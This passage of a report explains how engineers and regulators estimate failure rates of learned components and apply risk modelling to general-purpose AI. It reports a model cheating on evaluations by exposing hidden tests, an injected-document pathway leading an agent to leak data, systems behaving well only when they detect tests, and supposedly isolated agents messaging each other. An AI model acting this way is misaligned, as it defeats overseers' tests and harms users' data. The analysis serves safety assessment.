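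But a constant failure rate within each task can produce the same pattern if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. More than half of the attempts appear to fail in the first hour and only 8% of the remainder in the second, although the failure rate never changes within a task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks within the first hour, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

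Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any METR curve with a slope (β) of 1 or less could come either from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks whose failure rates rise. Of the 20 models Zhao examined in METR's newer data, 19 had a slope in this range. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 is therefore strong evidence against one failure rate shared by all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

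In METR's results, the agent's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, two attempts at the same task both succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if the attempts were independent coin tosses. A second attempt is therefore less useful as a backup than it would be if attempts were independent.

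Zhao uses repeated attempts to distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate on each task is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. In the example with two half-lives, both chances are 44%. If failure rates fall during a task, the single task with the same chance of success must be more than twice as long, and if they rise, it must be less than twice as long.

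In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose matching length was clearly more than double. For the five leading models in the older data, it was clearly less than double, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. The newer data are less consistent. The result held for nine of ten leading models or three of five, depending on which attempts Zhao paired, and for none of the ten when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

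This is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data cannot check. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, attempts must be independent once the task is fixed, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder per minute, the failure rate will seem to rise even when no errors are building up. Other evidence suggests that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steeply.

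*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested directly how task length affects success by varying the length of the same task across 10,664 recorded attempts. Success fell by a constant factor per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as Ord's original model predicts. In the others, success followed a threshold pattern, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did. A constant rate is a reasonable first guess for a long series of similar steps, but engineers would have to estimate it for each kind of task, and assuming it near a threshold could badly mislead them.

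### What counts as a failure

All of these estimates assume that someone can tell success from failure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

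| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for sampling error spans a factor of 8 under the standard rule, but changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks and makes the interval extremely wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

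The right rule depends on the event in the risk model. If the event is "the agent does not do the work as instructed", cheating is a failure, and 11.3 hours is the relevant figure. An analyst who wants to know what the agent could do against a badly protected computer system should treat a successful exploit as evidence of ability. The engineer has to make a similar choice about the camera's miss rate. If the detector reports an obstacle half a second late, a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second loses 15 metres of stopping distance. If 400 of the 100,000 test obstacles were detected that late, the miss probability is 0.005 if the engineer counts them as misses and 0.001 otherwise.

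## What do safety standards and regulators ask of learned components?

Standards bodies and regulators set many of the rules for what counts as a miss by the braking system and how many misses are acceptable. These rules usually treat hardware and software differently. A learned component fits them awkwardly because it is software whose errors engineers measure statistically, as they do for hardware.

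### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, dates from the late 1990s, and its second edition from 2010. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the standard's approach as novel for its time. Under the standard, engineers estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, whereas previously they had tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

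They give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least critical to 4 for the most. The National Academies report suggests SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an airliner's electronic flight controls. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* lists the targets below. The middle column is for functions needed at most once a year, and the right-hand column is for the rest.

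| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

These targets cover only random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. The standard classes every software failure as systematic, meaning it comes from a mistake in the design and will happen again in the same circumstances. Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard deliberately gives no probabilities for systematic failures, whether in software or hardware. A component instead has a "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of how suitable it is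 for a function at a given SIL. For software, the requirements mostly concern how developers work. One reason is that nobody can test a program for long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate, as Butler and Finelli showed.

By this definition a camera miss is systematic, because the same image produces the same miss every time, so it is left out of the calculated failure rate. If the braking system's brake failures are all random hardware failures, the calculated rate is once in 10 million hours, on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and it would be the same even if the camera missed one obstacle in ten. Including the sensors' misses doubles the rate if the misses are independent, which still meets SIL 2. If the radar misses everything that the camera misses, the rate rises to slightly more than once in 100,000 hours, which is too high even for SIL 1, and classifying the misses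 as systematic would leave 99% of the risk out of the calculated rate.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and likewise treats hardware and software differently. For the most critical functions, its usual hardware target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but its software requirements cover how the software is developed and tested. The standard deals with malfunctions, so it may not cover a camera missing a cyclist in fog, which can happen when nothing is broken.

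ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. The National Academies report describes it as applying to systems that work as intended but encounter foreseeable misuse or situations beyond their capabilities. Of the road standards, it comes closest to requiring a number for a learned component. It sets no universal limit on the remaining risk, so the manufacturer must choose one, justify it, and state how much testing will show that the system meets it. For example, if a manufacturer chose a limit of one failure to brake in a million hours, the failure-free test rule would require 3 million hours of driving.

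In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement for artificial intelligence in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its training and test data, and argue that it is safe, but it does not set a general failure rate.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on argument. According to the National Academies report, the standard requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. It doesn't set a minimum mileage or maximum crash rate that every vehicle must meet. The third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks.

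### Aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for whole aircraft functions. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire service life of all aircraft of that type, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Software has an assurance level from A to E instead of its own numerical target, and developers at the higher levels must produce more evidence that they designed and checked it properly.

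SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a standard for learned components in aircraft and air traffic control. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), classifies a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect, and the processors and sensors that support it as hardware, which can fail randomly. But it also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 could therefore count as correct if its requirements allowed two misses in 1,000. The requirements come from the particular system, and the presentation gives no general threshold.

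The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled data before installation and do not learn afterwards. It also excludes functions above level C, whose failure could cause serious injuries or a crash. It therefore does not cover the components that most need a very low failure rate.

SAE's first ballot on the draft standard produced about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

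The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that these would include scope for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and that a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

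EASA asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. EASA (2026) summarised this approach in September for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Authorities might ask an applicant how it chose and labelled its data, whether tests covered abnormal and borderline conditions, how it will detect a decline in performance after installation, and how the evidence connects to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA gives no required failure rate for learned components in the summary, but it states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, so the limits for the whole aircraft still apply.

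EASA calls its main method learning assurance. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) identify the method's central elements as definitions of how people will use the system and of the conditions in which the system and its learned component will operate. Those definitions determine which data can serve as evidence. For example, an error rate measured over dry runways does not support claims about performance over wet ones.

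### Nuclear plants

The NRC compares a plant's calculated risk with numerical guidelines, but it has a separate policy for software failures that could disable several safety systems at once. Since 1993, that policy has required designers of digital safety systems to assess whether the plant could cope with such a failure and, if it could not, to provide a different means of protection. In 2023, the agency began accepting risk calculations to justify alternatives.

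The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence that software in safety systems was developed well, and an independent examination of the finished product, which can include statistical testing. A learned component could also be tested statistically, but the results would depend on how well the test inputs matched those in the plant.

The two regulators and their Canadian counterpart issued joint principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, the amount of scrutiny depends on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI decides without a person. They do not set a target failure rate.

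The International Atomic Energy Agency published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in 2025. According to the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the report treats AI as an aid under strict human control, never as autonomous or a substitute for human expertise. The applications include detecting faults early and planning maintenance. If people check the results, an error in these tasks would not necessarily disable a safety system.

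Some in the industry want people to be less closely involved. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that at the agency's conference in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy suggested that AI could reduce the human share of running a plant to 5%. If people did so little of the work, regulators would have to rely much less on human checks and would need stronger evidence about the AI itself.

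### The National Academies study

The 2025 National Academies report, cited earlier on distribution shift, is the broadest official study of machine learning in safety-critical systems. It found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods and cultures. The report concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training gives little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee the same performance in all conditions. It called for new standards and test methods, and for engineers trained in both fields.

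The report illustrates the gap by noting that the best image classifier it cites is right 97% of the time on ImageNet, whereas a common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the 97% figure, from a 2019 paper, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. With one guess, its accuracy was about 84%. Both accuracies are also per image, while a limit of one in a billion usually applies to an hour of the whole system's operation.

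The gap remains when both rates are expressed per obstacle. If a car meets one obstacle every 100 hours, one braking failure in a billion hours is one failure in 10 million obstacles. The camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, a rate 10,000 times as high.

The National Academies report recommends dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. Engineers would collect enough training data to reach each target, and a separate team would specify and collect the test data. Separate targets would prevent the braking system's good results in clear weather from compensating for a 6% miss rate in fog.

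But engineers cannot confirm that the list of scenarios is complete for a public road. The report also acknowledges that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects used to test a monitor represent those it will encounter.

### How an assurance case works

Several of these standards and regulators require an assurance case, also called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. An assurance case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions, that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and test results or analyses at the bottom.

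*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a Fraunhofer paper by Burton and colleagues, uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for uncertainty in a safety argument itself. The evidence may be weak, the reasoning may have a gap, the claim may be the wrong one, or the argument may become invalid over time. In one method the paper describes, engineers add a second argument that gives reasons to trust each part of the first and lists the remaining doubts. They then have to explain why those doubts are too small to matter.

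Suppose the braking system's manufacturer claims that its camera misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000.

| Part of the argument | Statement | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The vehicle drives itself only in clear weather | It may fail to recognise fog |
| Evidence | The camera missed 40 of 99,000 obstacles in clear weather | The people who marked the obstacles may have overlooked some |
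| Inference | The miss rate on the road will be similar | The test obstacles may differ from those on the road |

If an engineer is 95% sure of each of three statements and the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all three hold is 0.95³, or 86%. If the doubts may be related, the probability could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Researchers have used Bayesian methods and evidence theory for such calculations, but the Fraunhofer paper points out that the starting percentages are uncertain judgements. Where engineers cannot measure a probability, the paper says they will probably rely largely on qualitative judgement.

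These doubts matter most for very strong claims. Suppose a manufacturer claims a miss rate of one in a billion, but there is a 14% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000. The average miss rate is then about 1.4 in 10,000, or 140,000 times the claimed rate.

### Numerical targets for learned components

Some engineers want to derive a numerical target for each learned component from the safety limit for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses this problem for aircraft, where developers measure prediction quality but safety assessments start from the hazards of the whole system.

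An engineer can use the fault tree to set a target for the camera. Suppose the braking system is allowed to fail on at most 0.00002 of demands, and the brakes account for half of that. The camera and radar can then miss the same obstacle in at most 0.00001 of cases. If the radar misses 0.01 of obstacles and the misses are independent, the camera can miss at most 0.001. If the engineer has no evidence about dependence, the camera's limit has to be 0.00001, because the radar might miss everything the camera misses. A failure-free test would then need about 300,000 obstacles instead of 3,000 to show that the camera meets its limit.

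The most serious objection is that a learned component's failure rate depends on the conditions in which it is used, so a camera that meets a target for average failure rate in one region may miss it in a foggier one. At aviation's strictest safety levels, even a perfectly representative test would take too long to show that a component meets the target.

Supporters can answer that engineers can set separate targets for fog and clear weather, and check them again as data arrive from vehicles in use. Testing is feasible for moderate targets, and an uncertainty wrapper or a reliability assessment model can provide estimates for each condition. A stated number is also useful because later evidence can prove it wrong, as Waymo's mileage could have done for its injury rate. This is a good answer for conditions that engineers have identified and sampled, but it does not help with those they have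 missed.

### Argument and process instead of numbers

The alternative is to judge how carefully developers built the component and whether their safety argument is convincing. Most standards already treat software this way, and the approach avoids claims that nobody can test.

The main objection, from Ladkin, is that nobody has reliably demonstrated that good methods cause good software. He imagines a summer intern using a theorem prover to check a design against its requirements. Even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements, the developer could report having used "formal methods", as the standard recommends for critical software. Similarly, a team could document the source of every training image and still produce a detector that misses cyclists.

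Ladkin proposes requiring proof about the product itself for ordinary software. Developers would write unambiguous safety requirements, show that the design meets them, and then show that the source code and the final machine code match the design. They cannot complete the first step for a camera detector, because nobody can write an unambiguous rule for which images contain a pedestrian. They can still use the method for the conventional code around the detector, such as to prove that an arithmetic error will not stop the program.

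A better reply from defenders of assurance cases is that a good argument includes measurements. The Fraunhofer paper concludes that a robust case needs both qualitative argument and quantitative evidence, and that engineers must keep revising it after the system enters service. This reply leaves much less disagreement with supporters of numerical targets, because both sides would measure error rates and differ mainly on whether a fixed limit should decide the outcome.

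### A conventional safeguard around the learned component

Engineers can also accept that the learned component will make mistakes and add a conventional safeguard. The National Academies report recommends designing systems that meet the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot do so alone, for example by adding fault detection or other sensors.

Consider a warehouse robot whose learned component chooses its route. A simple program uses a rangefinder to measure the distance to anything ahead, and applies the brakes when that distance falls to the robot's stopping distance:

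stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, travels 2 metres before it stops. The program doesn't need to identify the object or determine why the robot is heading for it.

Suppose the learned component steers towards an obstacle once in 100 hours, and the safeguard fails on one in 100,000 of those occasions. The robot then hits something once in 10 million hours. Without the safeguard, showing that the learned component achieves this rate would take 30 million failure-free hours. With the safeguard, 300 failure-free hours are enough to show that the learned component meets its own limit. Showing that the safeguard meets its limit takes 300,000 successful demands, which engineers can run on a test bench. They must test it on the kinds of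 obstacle that the learned component steers towards, because these may also be hard for the rangefinder to detect.

EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools. It says a tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Critics can object that a safeguard sometimes has to solve the same problem as the learned component. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. At that distance, a simple rangefinder may not distinguish a stopped lorry from a sign above the road. The safeguard will then cause crashes if it brakes for both, or fail to stop for the lorry if it ignores both. Engineers use learned detectors because simple rules are bad at telling such objects apart.

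One answer is to restrict what the vehicle does so that a simple safeguard is good enough. At 10 metres a second the stopping distance is about 13 metres, and it is easier to tell whether something is in the way at such short range. The restriction makes the vehicle slower and less useful, which a shuttle operator might accept but a motorway driver would not.

When no simple device can serve as the safeguard, designers often rely on a person. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little, and they need training, clear alerts and a practical way to take over. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten errors reduces the accident rate tenfold. But if the system makes only one error in 1,000 hours, the supervisor gets little practice and may catch fewer after a year of watching it work.

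## Can probabilistic risk assessment be applied to general-purpose AI?

The braking system's camera performs one task, so engineers know what counts as a failure. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model with access to a company's files, has no fixed function. The same system may write software, summarise medical records or help a criminal break into a network, so nobody can list everything that could go wrong. A conventional safeguard is also harder to build, because no simple device can check whether a page of code is dangerous.

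The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless calls on the developers who sign it to model and estimate "systemic" risks from the most advanced models (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists these risks as cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. Their paper compares two proposals and reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors helped develop the methods it discusses, but their account is still critical.

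### From a system's abilities to a level of risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the characteristics of the system instead of a list of accidents. They call these characteristics aspects and sort them into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet
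- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm

Assessors take each aspect in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for the system. They consider harm from both competence, such as a well-planned cyber attack, and incompetence, such as bad advice to a power plant. They can also look for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together, though the work grows quickly. Thirty aspects make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and Wisakanto and colleagues do not expect assessors to check every larger group.

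Assessors then trace a pathway from an aspect of the system to a harm. They can work forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards, as in a fault tree. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that answers questions by searching a store of documents.

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent adds outside documents to its store |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker can plant a document containing instructions |
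| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | A routine question retrieves the document, and the agent follows the instructions |
| Hazard near the harm | The agent forwards confidential data to the attacker |
| Impact domain | People's privacy and security |

The last step is to estimate severity and likelihood in bands, because nobody has the data for exact values. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the others continue down to 1 in 100 million. The only band below that covers probabilities of 1 in a trillion or less, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no band.

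Wisakanto and colleagues do not assign bands to the document example, so the ones below are invented. They cover one year.

| Step | Likelihood, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document | 1 in 10 to 1 |
| The agent retrieves it and follows the instructions | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| The leak causes $10 million to $200 million of damage | 1 in 10 to 1 |

Multiplying the lower limits gives 1 in 10,000 and multiplying the upper limits gives 1 in 10, so the result covers three likelihood bands. A table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. This amount of damage falls in the lowest severity band, so the risk level is 2, 3 or 4. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and record the highest estimate that still seems justified.

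Each step whose probability range spans a factor of ten makes the range of the result ten times wider, so the estimate for a long pathway is of little use unless assessors can narrow the range for some steps. Test results can help with this. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for one step. They also have to allow for repeated attempts, because an attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance of working on each try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries.

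The final levels are coarse too. Based on the band limits, a risk at level 4 could mean anything from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths. The summary of results shows the highest level found for each group of aspects, whereas Kaplan and Garrick would have added up the probabilities of the pathways. A hundred pathways at level 4 therefore look the same in the summary as one, although a separate table counts them.

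The framework is therefore better suited to finding hazards that need investigation than to calculating a total. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that its results will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible. They chose breadth over depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues think choosing among the resulting scenarios could be overwhelming.

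### Estimating the damage from cyber attacks

Scenario-based estimation, the first of the two proposals that Jackson and colleagues compare, covers fewer risks in more detail. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, developed it and applied it to cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

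expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × P(attack succeeds) × damage per successful attack

They divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that every step they include is necessary. If sᵢ means success at step i, then

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

Each probability depends only on the previous step. This is exact if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones, and an approximation otherwise.

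The analysts first estimate each factor as if AI were of no use to attackers, mostly from records that are a few years old. To estimate how much AI changes each factor, they use two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). An expert estimates what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task but nothing harder. With these estimates, analysts can convert a new system's benchmark score into expected damage. The conversion is least convincing for steps that neither benchmark tests, such as deceiving an employee.

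Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario has ten factors, with five benchmark tasks for each. For every combination of factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again. All nine had equal weight, unlike in Cooke's method.

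The simulation takes all the factors from one expert before moving on to the next. This matters for the same reason the state-of-knowledge correlation does. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors in the damage formula and another thinks it changes nothing. Their estimates of the total multiplier are 16 and 1, which average 8.5. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor first would give 1.5⁴, or about 5.

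The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some also seemed unaware of how unusual their answers were. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated how strongly the width of the expert's range correlated with the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without useful AI. The average of the group's total-risk distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a few very high values had a large effect on the expected damage.

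Because the full set of scenarios requires thousands of estimates, the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% too low, the expected damage would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts in some cases estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

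In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, so at least eight of the nine results depend on simulated experts. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

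### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. SaferAI uses such a network to organise its calculations. An earlier paper by Jackson and others, which Jackson and colleagues summarise, proposes that regulators use these networks to decide whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network would represent the main causes of the risk, including the state of the defences, rather than the steps of a single attack.

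California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a regulator requires an audit if an AI system creates more than a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year. All the numbers here are invented. The chance is 2% if the system can find new software vulnerabilities by itself and 0.4% if it cannot, and analysts are 30% sure that it can. The overall chance is

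0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.0088

This is just under the limit. The system then passes a test that 90% of systems with the ability and 20% of those without it would pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it has the ability rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. The chance of a billion-dollar attack rises to 1.5%, so the regulator orders an audit. If better defences had halved the 2%, the chance of an attack would have been 0.8%, and the regulator would not have needed an audit.

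The regulator can see which evidence changed the decision and how much the decision depends on judgement. If 70% of systems without the ability could pass the same test, the chance would be 0.97%, again just under the limit.

Large networks need many such judgements, because a quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no causes can need a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

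### Questions from the workshop

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their parameters as independent, although this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If three steps of an attack each succeed one time in ten, the attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries when the steps are independent, but up to once in ten when the same ability decides all three. Murray and colleagues reply that their estimates already depend on the benchmark score, which accounts for some of what the steps have in common. Estimating the rest is difficult because ten parameters make 45 pairs, and the extra estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove.

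The workshop also discussed whether the totals are lower bounds, since any list of scenarios leaves some out. But if analysts overestimate the listed scenarios, the sum could exceed the true total despite the omissions.

No catastrophe of the predicted kind has happened, so researchers cannot compare the predictions with actual events. They can, however, test parts of a risk model by experiment. For example, they can give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Using language models as experts introduces circularity, because the systems that estimate the risk are of the same kind as those that create it.

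Participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. That shared answer would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence if both models left out the same scenarios or relied on the same experts.

### When attackers change their plans

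An attack, unlike a pump failure, happens when and where someone chooses. Cox and others have argued that fixed attack probabilities can therefore mislead analysts who assess the risk of terrorism. If a defender protects the most likely target, attackers may choose another.

The same problem arises with misuse of AI. Suppose criminals can use either of two AI services, and half of their attacks succeed with each. In the past, 90% of attacks used service A. Its developer then adds safeguards that reduce the success rate of attacks using service A to 10%.

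| What the attackers do | Average success rate after the change |
|---|---|
| 90% keep using service A | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14% |
| All move to service B | 50% |

In a model with fixed shares, the safeguards would prevent 72% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but if every attacker switches to service B, the safeguards prevent none. If service B were less capable and only 30% of attacks using it succeeded, the safeguards would prevent some attacks, but the success rate would be 30% rather than the 12% that fixed shares imply.

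The strength of this objection depends on who the attackers are and how easily they can switch. Thousands of criminals send phishing emails without coordinating, and analysts can see from records roughly how the total activity changes from year to year, so they can treat it as a rate and revise it regularly. But a state agency planning to sabotage a power grid can study the defences and wait for an opportunity, and there are too few such attacks to estimate a rate.

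The objection also applies more to the probability that someone tries a particular method, which depends heavily on attackers' choices, than to the probability that the method works against a particular defence. Testers can estimate the second probability because it depends less on those choices. An analyst can keep that estimate and replace the first probability by assuming that attackers choose whatever works best. In the example this gives 50%, which is cautious because some attackers will not know about service B or will not bother to switch.

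Analysts can also build the responses of attackers and defenders into the risk model, but Jackson and colleagues note that this adds many parameters and more uncertainty. As alternatives, they mention producing new risk models often or simulating attackers and defenders as separate agents. Workshop participants doubted that the few people who build these models could keep up with new risks.

### When the system behaves differently in tests

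Workshop participants raised the concern that an AI system may recognise when it is being evaluated. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testing becomes less effective against systems that can detect the tests and adapt to them.

This undermines the failure-free test rule. If the system recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests, and behaves well in them regardless of how it would behave in use, only the other 300 provide any information. If those 300 resemble real use, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the system recognises every test, the results don't support any limit.

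More testing may not reduce uncertainty. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and that such a system would recognise every test. If a safe system would also pass every test, the estimate stays at 10% however many tests the system passes.

A system may behave differently in tests than in use without any intention to deceive, for example because test questions are shorter or tidier than real ones. This is an ordinary distribution shift, and engineers can reduce it by collecting more realistic tests. If the system instead responds to signs that it is being tested, each more realistic test may still contain some other sign. Engineers cannot correct for this by reweighting the results, because every result comes from a test.

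Observing the system in real use avoids this problem, but the evidence comes only after people are exposed to the risk. Developers can also limit what the system can reach, so that a failure does little harm whatever the cause. The system's risk then depends on whether those limits work, which may be easier to test than its behaviour. But developers can be wrong about the limits. METR's August 2026 report on an attack on Hugging Face describes supposedly isolated AI agents that had been exchanging messages.

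### Are explicit estimates better than unstated ones?

Supporters of these methods concede most of the problems above. They reply that developers already decide whether to release each system, and that a developer who releases one without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable. Murray and colleagues argue that a stated number can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage does not change, reviewers know that the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to test. Reviewers can also use numbers to find where experts disagree. If two estimates of the total differ by a factor of 20, reviewers can compare the separate factors to see whether the dispute is about the number of attackers or the damage each attack causes.

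Records could show a tenfold increase in common harms such as ransomware, but they are much less informative about catastrophes. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is 99%. If it is 1 in 10,000 a year, that chance is 99.9%, so ten years without a catastrophe would hardly favour either estimate.

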